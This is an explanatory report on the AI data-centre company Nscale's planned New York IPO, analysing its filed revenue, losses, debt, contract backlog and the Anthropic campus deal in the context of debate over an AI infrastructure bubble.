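# Nscale's planned IPO, the AI listings of 2025 and 2026, and the question of an AI infrastructure bubble

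## Nscale's business and the steps to a stock-market listing

Nscale, a London company founded by Josh Payne in 2024, builds data centres and rents out the artificial intelligence (AI) chips inside them. On 18 September 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) on the New York Stock Exchange. CoreWeave, an American company in the same business, listed in March 2025. The chip designer Cerebras and the AI developer Anthropic listed in 2026, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has filed papers that are not yet public. The accounts these companies publish give outsiders a detailed view of what AI data centres cost and who pays for them, so they have become evidence in a dispute over whether the industry is building more computing capacity than customers will pay for.

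### What a neocloud sells

Nscale is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips in data centres. Wang and Vinn (2026), in *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say*, attribute the rise of neoclouds to demand for AI computing that exceeds what the hyperscalers can supply. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Nscale also calls itself a hyperscaler in its press releases, but the businesses differ, and hyperscalers are often customers of neoclouds. In October 2025, for example, Nscale announced that it would deploy around 200,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft.

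The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the type that trains and runs most AI models. Customers remotely use thousands of them, wired together, along with the storage and software needed to run them as one machine. Nscale (2025) offers this both in data centres it owns and in colocated ones, where it takes space in another company's building. Nscale argues that it deserves a high share price because it owns every layer, from the power supply to the software, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. In 2026 it agreed to buy the software firm Anyscale for about $1.65 billion.

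### One dollar through the business

Neoclouds spend investors' money first on land and electricity. Power is the scarcer of the two, so the industry measures the size of a data centre in megawatts, a unit of electrical power, rather than floor space. Nscale plans to run 104,000 GPUs on 234 megawatts at Barstow in Texas, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. That is about 440 GPUs per megawatt. A company that owns a site can still wait years for power. *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reports that Nscale's flagship British site, in Essex, still lacked its 90-megawatt grid connection in July 2026 and was unlikely to have power in time for its planned 2027 opening.

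The next step is construction, which takes 24 to 36 months for a fixed data centre, according to Computer Weekly. Prefabricated modules can arrive in months. Nscale runs modular units at Glomfjord in Norway. It once planned to buy Kontena, which makes such modules, but later announced that the two companies had dropped the deal. Nscale can also lease instead of building, as at Barstow.

Then the company fills the halls with chips. It usually has a customer by this point, because a neocloud tends to sign a multi-year contract before the site exists and use it to persuade lenders. The headline figure, total contract value, is all the money that customers would pay over the full life of signed contracts, including for capacity not yet built. The Next Web points out that a deal's full value enters this total as soon as both sides sign, possibly years before any chips are switched on. Nscale's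 total contract value was $103.4 billion at the end of August 2026. Accountants use a narrower measure, remaining performance obligations, which covers contracted revenue not yet earned and follows set rules.

Many contracts in this business are take-or-pay, meaning that the customer pays for delivered capacity even if it doesn't use it. Lenders like these contracts because idle chips still bring in revenue. But the clause doesn't protect a neocloud that can't deliver the capacity, for example because its building has no electricity.

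Once the chips are running, the company collects rent and starts to repay its lenders. The margin can be thin, as an example with invented round numbers shows. Suppose a neocloud spends one dollar on a site, with 20 cents from shareholders and 80 cents from lenders at 10% interest. A customer pays 30 cents a year for five years, and power and staff cost 5 cents a year. Of the remaining 25 cents a year, about 21 go to paying off the loan in equal instalments, and shareholders keep 4. After five years the shareholders have their 20 cents back and no profit, apart from whatever the ageing chips can still earn. If the site opens a year late, interest adds 8 cents to the loan, the yearly instalment rises to about 23 cents, and shareholders recover only 9 of their 20 cents by the time the contract ends.

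Accountants class the same dollar as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips, and spread the cost over each asset's useful life. If the company spreads the whole dollar over five years, the charge is 20 cents a year. Rent of 30 cents, minus 5 cents of running costs and the 20-cent charge, leaves an operating profit of 5 cents. The first year's interest is 8 cents, so the company reports a net loss of 3 cents even though every chip was rented. If it assumes a useful life of six years, the charge falls to about 17 cents and the net loss becomes a tiny profit, although no extra cash has come in.

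An operating loss is the loss from running the business, before interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. A net loss also includes interest, tax and those changes in value. A neocloud that is still building pays staff and lenders while it collects little rent, so both kinds of loss are normal at this stage and don't prove that the finished sites will lose money. Nscale had a net loss of $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026).

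### From crypto mining to a $14.6 billion valuation

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a Melbourne company that provided infrastructure for mining cryptocurrency. Payne, who had earlier worked in coal mining, helped to found Arkon. Moving from crypto to AI is a fairly short step because both need sites with plenty of cheap electricity and computers that run day and night. Nscale began trading under its own name in May 2024. Two years later, a reorganisation reunited the two businesses under Nscale Limited, the company that now hopes to list.

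In July 2025 Nscale announced a Norwegian project with OpenAI and the industrial investor Aker, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. In September it raised $1.1 billion in a round that Aker led. Nscale called the round the largest Series B (a company's second main round of venture funding) in European history. Aker put in $285 million of cash and land for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Those terms imply a company value of about $3.1 billion, which matches Wang and Vinn's figure.

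Nvidia, Dell and Nokia, which all sell data-centre equipment, also took part. Circular financing is when a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. It can be a sensible way to help a young market grow, but it makes demand harder to judge because part of the customer's spending came from the supplier.

In March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a further $2 billion round at a valuation of $14.6 billion, nearly five times the September figure. Aker led again, this time with the American investor 8090 Industries. The $2 billion includes the proceeds of an earlier SAFE, an agreement under which an investor pays upfront and receives shares later, so the announced sums of the successive rounds cannot simply be added together. As part of the same deal, Nscale absorbed its Norwegian joint venture with Aker.

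Three well-known directors joined at this point: Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer of Meta; Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who also worked at Meta; and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo who sits on the boards of Costco and Berkshire Hathaway. *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED*, the entry in Britain's company register, Companies House, dates their appointments to 25 February 2026, the day three other directors left. By then the company was preparing to list.

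### The steps of an IPO

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The usual form is the S-1, which contains the company's accounts and a list of risk factors. Most companies begin with a confidential filing, a draft S-1 that SEC staff review before the public can see it. This lets the company correct its accounts or cancel the offering without showing its figures to competitors.

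| Step | What happens | How far Nscale has got |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring banks | Banks advise on the sale and look for buyers | Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan by February 2026, later joined by Morgan Stanley |
| Confidential filing | SEC staff comment on a draft S-1 | 17 February 2026, with amended drafts in May, June and August |
| Public S-1 | Investors see the accounts and risks for the first time | 18 September 2026 |
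| Amendments | The company updates figures and answers the SEC | 12 November 2026 |
| Price range | The company names a number of shares and a likely price, and presents itself to investors | Not reached |
| Pricing | The SEC clears the S-1, and the company and its banks fix the price | Not reached |
| Trading | The shares change hands on the exchange | Not reached |

Nscale has done most of the paperwork for its listing but has not started selling shares. It left the number of shares and the price range blank in the S-1, as companies commonly do in a first public filing, so the document contains no official valuation. The valuations of $35 billion and more that appeared in the press during 2026 came from reports about what Nscale hoped for.

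The pace of a listing varies a good deal. Alliance Laundry, which makes washing machines, took 25 days in 2025 to go from public S-1 to exchange approval, according to Alliance Laundry's *all sec filings*. Andersen's *all sec filings* shows that the tax adviser took almost three months for the same steps. Nscale spent seven months in the confidential stage. The aircraft maker Beta spent eleven weeks there, according to Beta's *sec filings*. A long review does not prove that a company is in trouble, and Nscale was reorganising its companies and signing its largest contracts during those months.

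A company can halt its IPO at any point before pricing. The advertising-technology firm Liftoff was further along than Nscale and seeking up to $762 million when it postponed its IPO in a falling market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone-Backed Liftoff Postpones IPO on Technology Selloff* (2026). Nscale has postponed its listing to 2027, most likely March, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026).

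Nscale expects its directors, executives and nearly all existing holders to sign lock-ups, which are promises not to sell their shares for 180 days. Even after trading begins, only a small part of the company may change hands until the lock-ups end, so the price reflects the views of relatively few buyers and sellers.

### Too many data centres, or shares that cost too much

People who speak of an "AI bubble" often treat two claims as one, though either can be true without the other. The first is that companies are overbuilding, meaning that customers will not pay enough to cover the cost of all the capacity being built. The second is that there is a bubble in the strict sense, meaning that asset prices are well above what the assets' future earnings can justify.

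Suppose a company has no debt and a single data centre that cost $100 million. Customers fill the centre, and after running costs it earns $15 million a year for ten years, a return of about 8% a year on the cost, so nobody has overbuilt. If investors value the company at $300 million, its shares are in a bubble even though the data centre is a success. The centre will earn only $150 million in total, half of what the investors paid.

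Now suppose that customers want only part of the capacity, and the same centre earns $6 million a year. It would earn $60 million over ten years but cost $100 million, so the company should not have built it. But if investors have noticed and value the company at $40 million, a new shareholder also earns about 8% a year. This is overbuilding without a bubble, and the people who paid for the construction have already taken the loss.

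The two questions need different evidence. A fall in share prices is evidence about what investors will pay, and it can happen while every chip is in use. Rents and the share of chips in use are more direct evidence about overbuilding, but take-or-pay contracts make them harder to interpret because the customer owes the neocloud rent even for idle chips. The first loss from overbuilding therefore falls on the customer, and it reaches the neocloud only if the customer cannot pay or declines to renew when the contract ends.

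Share prices and construction affect each other through finance. When share prices are high, a neocloud can raise money cheaply and build sites that more cautious investors would not have funded. When prices fall, a company with willing customers may be unable to finance the capacity it has promised them. Nscale is exposed to this risk because a listing would bring in cash from new shareholders and give it access to a wider range of lenders.

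## Nscale's revenue, losses and debts in its filings

In its S-1 of 18 September, Nscale reported revenue of $140.6 million for the first half of 2026, up from $10.4 million a year earlier, and a net loss of $1,020.1 million. In the amendment of 12 November, it estimated revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion for the nine months to the end of September.

The nine-month estimates are less reliable than the annual figures. The accounting firm KPMG audited the accounts for 2024 and 2025, Rijo reports. KPMG had neither audited nor reviewed the estimates, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). Nscale had not finished closing its books for the quarter, and warned that the final amounts could change materially. Nscale also qualifies as an "emerging growth company" under US law, which lets it publish two years of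 audited accounts instead of three and exempts it from the rule that its auditor must test its financial controls.

### Growth from a very small base

Nscale's first-half revenue grew by 1,252% between 2025 and 2026, mostly because it started so low, at about $1.7 million a month. If Nscale had earned twice that in the first half of 2025, the same 2026 revenue would have been an increase of 576%. Growth cannot continue at 1,252% for long, since two more years of it would take first-half revenue to about $1.9 billion in 2027 and $26 billion in 2028.

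Nscale earned about $12 million in revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and, according to The Next Web, about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026. Subtraction gives about $104 million for the second quarter and $167 million for the third. Quarterly revenue rose by about $25 million, then $67 million, then $63 million. The comparison with 2025 doesn't show that growth in dollars stopped accelerating in the third quarter. One quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, though, because a neocloud's revenue jumps when a site opens. Nscale attributed much of its first-half growth to chips at sites in Portugal and Norway that began operating during those months.

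At its third-quarter rate, Nscale's revenue would be about $668 million a year. The Next Web (2026) reports that Nscale has told investors its annual revenue could reach about $18.1 billion, a figure the company calls illustrative. That is 27 times the current rate, and most of the difference would have to come from data centres Nscale has not yet built.

Nscale has also become less dependent on a single customer. Its largest customer supplied 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025. Revenue from the largest customer rose from about $24 million in all of 2025 to about $73 million in those six months, while revenue from all other customers rose from $9 million to $67 million. The largest customer's share may rise again, because Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion of the $103.4 billion in contracts.

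### Why the net loss is twice the operating loss

Nscale's estimates for the nine months to 30 September include both kinds of loss. The last three rows of this table follow from the first three.

| Nine months to 30 September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $21.3m | $307.5m |
| Operating loss | $67.6m | $837.5m |
| Net loss | $433.3m | $1,691.9m |
| Net loss minus operating loss | $365.7m | $854.4m |
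| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $3.17 | $2.72 |
| Net loss per dollar of revenue | $20.34 | $5.50 |

Nscale's net loss of $5.50 per dollar of revenue is very large, though the ratio fell from $7.26 in the first half of the year to about $4.03 in the third quarter. Half of the net loss came from items outside the operating result, so the ratio is a poor measure of how well the data centres are performing.

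Interest can explain only a small part of the $854 million gap. At 10% a year, Nscale would have had to owe more than $11 billion for the full nine months to accrue that much interest. It owed $137.4 million at the end of June, as Dina reports in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026). Its debt rose to $5.5 billion by the end of September. Even if it had owed all of that from the start of July, the quarter's interest at 10% a year would be about $138 million. Interest on leased buildings could add to this if the debt total excludes leases.

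The rest most likely comes from a change in the value of financial instruments, meaning agreements that Nscale will settle in shares. Suppose an investor pays a company $100 million for notes that will later turn into 10 million shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the shares rise to $25, the company owes the investor shares worth $250 million. Accounting rules can require the company to record the extra $150 million as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash and the loss arose because investors now value it more highly. Existing shareholders still lose out, because they are giving up part of the company for less than it is now worth.

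This also happened at Sharon AI, another neocloud, which reported a net loss of $423.8 million for the second quarter of 2026. It attributed $400.4 million of the loss to convertible notes that had become more valuable as its share price rose. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $0.6 million.

At least one Nscale instrument could have produced such a loss: a $433 million SAFE, an upfront payment for later shares, which the company announced on 1 October 2025 (Nscale, 2025). By March 2026 Nscale's valuation had risen nearly fivefold from its September level. If the SAFE entitled its holders to shares at roughly the September price, those shares had become worth far more than $433 million, and the difference would count as a loss. The loss would be small if the SAFE's share price was close to the March price.

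The SAFE came too late to explain the 2025 gap, so older instruments or other items must have caused it. Interest cannot explain most of the 2025 gap either, because $366 million of interest in nine months would imply borrowings of nearly $5 billion at 10%, and Nscale's debt at the end of 2025 was only $78.9 million. Tax, currency movements and losses at the former joint venture in Norway may have contributed to the gaps in both years.

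These items affect cash differently. Companies usually pay interest in cash, while a revaluation uses none. The operating loss also includes costs that use no cash in the same period, mainly depreciation, which is the yearly charge for chips and buildings Nscale has already bought. But it leaves out most of the company's current spending on new sites, which will appear as depreciation in later years.

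A neocloud can take in cash while reporting a loss. Nebius, a competitor, had a net loss in the second quarter of 2026 but generated $2.25 billion of cash from its operations, according to The Energy Mag. Customers had paid in advance for capacity, and about 70% of the quarter's new deals included prepayments. Nscale has less of this protection in its largest deal, which is with Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) explains that the amount Nscale can collect from Anthropic depends on delivery and on the service being available.

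### Do the costs simply come before the revenue?

Nscale expects its profit margins to improve, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). The argument for this is that Nscale's costs come before its revenue. Under one of the Anthropic agreements, the paid term for each block of capacity begins only after Anthropic accepts it. By then Nscale has paid for the building, the power equipment, the chips and the staff who install them. At the time of the S-1, Nscale had five data centres running and was working on 12 more. It had deployed about 25,000 GPUs, roughly 5% of the 461,000 in its active and signed contracts.

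The accounts give some support to this explanation. The table below uses Rijo's figures from the S-1, with the second half of 2025 worked out by subtraction. "Cost of revenue" means the direct cost of providing the service, such as electricity and rented space, and here it excludes depreciation.

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.4m | $22.6m | $140.6m |
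| Cost of revenue | $7.8m | $37.8m | $189.6m |
| Cost of revenue per dollar of revenue | $0.75 | $1.67 | $1.35 |
| Product and technology costs | $7.9m | $12.0m | $51.3m |
| Product and technology costs per dollar of revenue | $0.76 | $0.53 | $0.36 |

Direct costs jumped ahead of revenue in the second half of 2025, before the new sites in Portugal and Norway began to generate revenue. The ratio of direct costs to revenue fell when those sites opened. This pattern would be expected if Nscale were paying for space and staff some months before customers started paying rent.

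But in the first half of 2026 Nscale still spent $1.35 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue, not counting the cost of the chips. The gap between direct costs and revenue also grew, from $15 million to $49 million. Some of that gap is probably due to sites that opened partway through the period and so had months of costs with little or no rent. If so, direct costs should fall below revenue once those sites have run for a few full quarters. If they don't, Nscale's prices are too low or its running costs are too high, and opening more sites won't fix that.

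Product and technology costs, which include pay for the engineers who write Nscale's software, should keep shrinking relative to revenue, because a company doesn't need ten times as many programmers to run ten times as many chips. The same is true of lawyers, accountants and head-office staff, and some of this year's spending on the reorganisation and the listing should not recur.

Nscale's savings from size have been modest so far. Its total operating costs (revenue plus the operating loss) rose about thirteenfold, from $89 million in the first nine months of the previous year to $1,145 million in the same period this year, while revenue rose about fourteenfold. Direct costs and product and technology costs came to $241 million in the first half. Even if Nscale spent that much again in the third quarter alone, about $660 million of the nine-month total would still come from items such as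 depreciation, administration and shares awarded to staff. Administrative costs should grow more slowly than revenue, but depreciation will grow with every chip that Nscale installs.

Electricity costs also rise with each new rack of chips, as does rent at the four of Nscale's five operating sites where it uses someone else's building. If Nscale moves towards owning its sites, it will pay less rent but have more depreciation and interest. Depreciation could grow faster than revenue for a while, because Nscale starts depreciating a chip when it is ready for use, which may be before a customer accepts it.

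Interest will be a much larger cost than it has been. On $5.5 billion of debt, it would be about $330 million a year at 6% or $550 million at 10%, which is between half and four-fifths of annualized third-quarter revenue. Much of the debt is for sites that don't yet earn anything. Companies normally add interest on a construction project to the cost of the asset, so some of this interest will reach the income statement later, as depreciation.

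Revaluation losses rise and fall with the value of Nscale's shares, not with the number of open sites. They stop when the instruments convert into shares, which commonly happens at a listing. Until then, the convertible notes that Nscale issued in September could add new losses.

The company's own illustration implies much lower costs relative to revenue. It pairs $18.1 billion of revenue with adjusted earnings of about $13.6 billion, The Next Web reports. Adjusted earnings usually exclude interest, tax and depreciation, so on that basis all other costs would have to total about 25 cents per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, direct costs and product and technology costs alone came to $1.71 per dollar. They would have to fall by about 85% relative to revenue, and that would leave nothing for administration. Such a fall is possible because Nscale has opened only a small part of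 what it has contracted to build, but there is no evidence of it in the accounts so far.

### Cash, debt and the need for more capital

At the end of September, Nscale had $3.58 billion of cash and $5.52 billion of debt, leaving net debt of $1.94 billion. It took on nearly all of the $5.52 billion in the third quarter. By 25 September it had issued $2.36 billion of convertible notes. If the debt total includes these notes at about face value, new loans and other borrowing added roughly another $3 billion during the quarter.

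Nscale can owe much less than the loans it has announced, because these are delayed-draw loans, which let a company take the money in stages as it needs it. In February Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan secured on its chips, but its total debt four months later was a tenth of that. On 31 August Nscale (2026) announced two more, of up to $1.85 billion for Ward County in Texas and up to $1.2 billion for Madison in North Carolina. These two loans will mainly fund capital expenditure on chips and related equipment at the two sites, and together they are worth about ten times the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

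Nscale needs cash mainly for construction, which costs far more than its everyday losses. Its operating loss averaged $93 million a month over the nine months, and at that pace $3.58 billion would last more than three years. Nscale acknowledged in the amended filing that it will have to raise more money, both to run the company and to expand it, and Dobler (2026) reports in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* that it needs further financing for 2027.

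The campus for Anthropic in West Virginia alone needs at least $30 billion more, according to Dina. All of Nscale's cash at the end of September would cover about 12% of that. At the time of the S-1, the company had no binding commitments for the financing it considered necessary for the Anthropic contracts. It later announced the convertible notes, including a further $1 billion from Nvidia expected in mid-November, but did not say whether the money was for Anthropic's capacity. The listing would not have filled the gap either, since press reports in August put the planned share sale at up to $3 billion, at most a tenth of what the campus still needs.

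## Nscale's $103 billion of contracts and the data centres still to be built

Nscale needs so much capital because it has promised customers far more computing power than it can supply today. Dina reports that its contracts were worth a total of $105.8 billion on 12 November 2026. Only $6.4 billion of that came from active contracts, under which Nscale has begun to provide the service. From the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026, the company earned about $360 million in revenue, roughly 0.3% of the contract total.

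### What the total counts

| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5bn | $38.0bn | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6bn | $103.4bn | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4bn | $105.8bn | 6.0% |

Between August and November, the value of Nscale's active contracts grew by $3.8 billion and the total by $2.4 billion, so the value of contracts signed but not started fell from $100.8 billion to $99.4 billion. This is a sign that the company has begun to deliver, though from a very low level.

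Each company decides how to calculate total contract value. Remaining performance obligations follow accounting rules, and for Nscale they would probably be lower. Taking out revenue already earned would barely change the total. A bigger reason to expect a lower figure is that Anthropic may end up paying less than the $44.6 billion maximum that Rijo reports for its agreements. The accounting rules exclude capacity that a customer may order but has not committed to buy, and generally exclude payments that depend on uncertain events until the company is very likely to receive them. But a contract usually still counts even if the customer can cancel when the supplier misses a deadline. Neither figure shows investors how likely Nscale is to finish its data centres on time.

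In early August, Nscale was showing investors a contract total of roughly $51 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. By 31 August, the total had reached $103.4 billion. Anthropic's agreements account for about 85% of the increase, and The Energy Mag attributes the rest to contracts with other AI developers. The increase is therefore much stronger evidence of one company's demand for computing power than of rising demand across the market.

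Nscale had also depended heavily on one customer before that. Microsoft's contracts are worth about $43.8 billion and run until 2033, according to 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. If Microsoft had signed all of them by early August, it accounted for about 86% of the $51 billion. Customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic made up about $15 billion of the August total.

### How Nscale gets to $18 billion a year

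Nscale has shown investors an "illustrative" annual revenue of $18.1 billion, which is the $103.4 billion value of its contracts divided by their average length of 5.7 years. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, points out that this figure assumes Nscale and its customers fulfil every contract.

It also assumes that all the contracts run at the same time. Suppose a company has two three-year contracts worth $30 million each, and the second starts when the first ends. Their total value is $60 million and their average term is three years, so the same division gives $20 million a year, but the company earns only $10 million a year.

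Nscale's largest contracts should overlap for several years. One Microsoft contract runs for five years with deliveries from 2026, and Anthropic's six-year contract should begin in late 2027 or 2028. Annual revenue could therefore come close to $18 billion around the end of the decade if Nscale opens its sites on schedule. It could not reach that level much earlier, because Anthropic's contract accounts for $7.4 billion of it.

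Counting only active contracts gives a more cautious estimate. Over an average of 5.7 years, their $6.4 billion would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. That is about two-thirds more than Nscale's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the company can expect substantial growth from contracts it has already started to serve. But $1.1 billion is only 6% of the earlier estimate of $18.1 billion.

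### The Anthropic contract, step by step

The land for the contract is a site in West Virginia called Monarch. In March 2026 Nscale agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation, which held the rights to acquire the site's 2,250 acres, according to Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026). The Information reports that the seller was seven weeks old and had come out of a merger between the site's developer and 8090 Industries, the investment firm that had just co-led Nscale's $2 billion funding round. 8090 therefore appears to have had an interest on both sides of the purchase.

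Monarch will have its own power plant and electrical grid. Nscale will therefore avoid waiting for a grid connection, the kind of wait that has delayed its British site, but it will have to pay for a power plant as well as a data centre.

On 26 August Aker (2026) announced that Nscale had signed a contract worth around $45 billion with an undisclosed customer at Monarch. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale confirmed this in its S-1 three weeks later.

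Anthropic will rent about 460 megawatts for six years in the first of three buildings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. That is about as much electricity as 345,000 American homes use at any one time. Nscale will fill the building with Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation. An earlier plan for the whole campus called for 430,000 GPUs using 1,350 megawatts. At the same density, Anthropic's share would be about 147,000. Nscale has contracted for about 194,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, according to The Next Web, but they could arrive late. Nvidia owns shares in Nscale but has no obligation to give it priority when chips are scarce, Dina reports.

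The schedule is tight. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* gives late 2027 as the expected opening date, about 16 months after the signing and 21 months after Nscale agreed to buy the site. A fixed data centre normally takes 24 to 36 months to build, though the previous developer's work on the site may save some time, and Nscale can open the building in stages. 李 gives 2028 as the date for the first two gigawatts of the campus, so the full power supply may arrive after the first chips.

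Anthropic starts paying for each block of capacity when it accepts it. Anthropic may terminate the contract if Nscale misses certain milestones or fails to meet strict standards for continuous supply, according to 李. Nscale could therefore still lose its tenant after a data centre opens if the site keeps breaking down.

These terms make it harder for Nscale to raise the $30 billion or more that the campus still needs. Lenders will want Anthropic's payments to be secure, but that depends on Nscale building on time, which it can't do without the loans. Anthropic's own ability to pay is a separate risk. Nscale may solve the problem by raising money for one stage at a time, although each delay in raising it would use up part of an already short schedule.

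### A rough calculation of rent against cost

The rough calculation below tests whether $44.6 billion is enough to cover the cost of the building and its chips. It assumes that Anthropic pays the full amount in six equal yearly instalments of about $7.4 billion. It also assumes that running costs take 25% of the rent, the share used in Nscale's illustration of its future earnings.

The cost of Anthropic's 460 megawatts can be estimated in two ways. The Next Web, citing planning documents, puts the full campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Anthropic's capacity is about 34% of the campus, and its proportional share of the cost is $24.2 billion. The other estimate is the $30 billion that Nscale says it still has to raise.

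| | Share of the planning estimate | Nscale's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building, power and chips | $24.2bn | $30.0bn |
| Rent per year | $7.4bn | $7.4bn |
| Rent per year for each dollar of cost | 31 cents | 25 cents |
| Left each year after running costs | $5.6bn | $5.6bn |
| Left after six years, minus the cost | $9.3bn | $3.5bn |
| Yearly return if nothing has any value at the end | about 10% | about 3% |

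If the cost is $24.2 billion, Nscale could borrow all of it at 10% interest and repay the loan from this one contract. At $30 billion, the contract returns only about 3% a year, almost certainly less than lenders would charge. To break even with interest at 10%, Nscale would then need the building, power plant and used chips it still owns after six years to be worth about $10 billion in total.

That is possible, because buildings and power plants last much longer than six years. But their value in 2033 or 2034 depends on whether anyone wants to rent them then, and the contract gives no information about that. The calculation also leaves out tax, interest during construction and the cost of opening late, so the real return would be lower.

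Figures from other sites suggest that the planning estimate is reasonable. The research group Epoch AI reports that roughly $35 billion of debt is financing more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic. That is up to $35 million per megawatt, almost exactly the figure for Monarch's chips. For the buildings in those projects, Epoch AI counts $15.2 billion of loans for 1.43 gigawatts, or about $11 million per megawatt, compared with $18 million at Monarch. Monarch's power plant probably accounts for some of the difference, and loans rarely cover the whole cost of a building.

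Nscale's minimum of $30 billion is harder to compare. If all the money is for Anthropic's building, it comes to $65 million per megawatt, about a quarter more than the planning estimate. That may include the early cost of roads, pipes and generators that the other two buildings will share. If so, the later buildings would be cheaper, but Nscale would benefit only if it had tenants for them.

### Capacity in operation, under contract and planned

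Nscale's capacity figures range from a few dozen megawatts to eight gigawatts, depending on what they include.

| Stage | Megawatts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating (estimate) | 55 to 75 | About 25,000 GPUs in five data centres |
| Active and contracted, 31 August | 1,370 | All capacity in signed contracts, including the operating part |
| Planned at Monarch beyond Anthropic's share | about 890 | The rest of the three-building campus |
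| Possible at Monarch in the long run | up to 8,000 | The most the site might support, including the capacity above |

The total of 1,370 megawatts comes from EconoTimes. The operating figure is an estimate based on the number of chips. Nscale plans about 336 GPUs per megawatt across all its contracts and about 440 at Barstow, Texas. At those densities, the 25,000 GPUs it was running when it filed the S-1 would need 57 to 74 megawatts, or about 4% to 5% of its contracted capacity.

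Nscale's contract value and contracted capacity both rose in August. Capacity grew by about 540 megawatts from the 831 that The Next Web reported early in the month, and Anthropic took 460 megawatts of the increase.

Two American sites, Monarch and one in Ward County, Texas, make up a little over half of the contracted total. Nscale plans about 275 megawatts for Microsoft in Ward County, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. Nscale generally signs up a customer first, but it also has a loan for a site of up to 40 megawatts in Madison, North Carolina, where it has not identified a main customer.

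Nscale plans to add 115 megawatts at Narvik, Norway. Nscale (2026) announced in May that it might receive $790 million for this expansion, but the banks had not committed to provide it.

The eight gigawatts at Monarch are much further off. At the planning documents' cost per megawatt, a campus of that size would cost about $420 billion, four times the value of all Nscale's contracts. Nscale has also claimed involvement with 50 data centres, but The Times found only 11 on its website, according to a passage quoted on Wikiwand, a mirror of Wikipedia. Nscale counted 17 in its S-1, including those it was still working on.

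### Microsoft, Google and OpenAI change their plans

Microsoft was a prospective customer for Monarch before Anthropic. In March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts, the whole planned campus. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree but usually doesn't oblige either to proceed, and Microsoft withdrew during the summer.

At Anthropic's price per megawatt, 1.35 gigawatts would be worth about $131 billion. Nscale's contract total was about $51 billion in early August, so it can't have included the letter at anything like full value. This makes the total more credible, because it suggests that Nscale did not count a deal that wasn't yet firm. Readers of the press releases could more easily mistake the deal for a firm one. SiliconANGLE still described Microsoft as Monarch's main tenant in August.

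Google also considered the capacity that went to Anthropic. Microsoft left the talks while reviewing its data centres and how much of their power it should generate on site, according to an unnamed source in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026). The same person said Google's talks failed after a review of its computing needs and capital expenditure. Microsoft declined to comment and Google did not respond.

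Capelouto sees the three companies' interest as a sign of how fiercely AI companies are competing for computing power. Google and Microsoft, two of the richest buyers in the world, looked at the site and declined, which could suggest the opposite, but Google's reasons don't point to weak demand. Its executives had said in July that it was short of computing power and was giving priority to frontier AI development, which it does on its own infrastructure. Google's parent, Alphabet, was also spending more cash than it took in. A company in that position may turn down a good site because it has better uses for its money. Microsoft's reasons are less clear, and its concern about on-site power may apply to any tenant at Monarch.

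Microsoft remains a very large customer elsewhere. In September 2025 it signed a binding five-year contract worth about $6.2 billion for Narvik, with deliveries in stages from 2026 (Aker, 2025). SiliconANGLE describes another contract, reportedly worth $14 billion, for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips at four sites. The two total about $20 billion, or less if they overlap, so more than half of Microsoft's $43.8 billion must come from other agreements. Microsoft signed one of these, also for Narvik, in spring 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

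OpenAI was going to be an Nscale customer in Norway and at Stargate UK, the British part of OpenAI's data-centre programme, with a first site planned at a former coal power station in Northumberland. It pulled out of both in April 2026, 李 reports. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* describes the British decision as a pause. OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation, and said the project would resume under the "right conditions".

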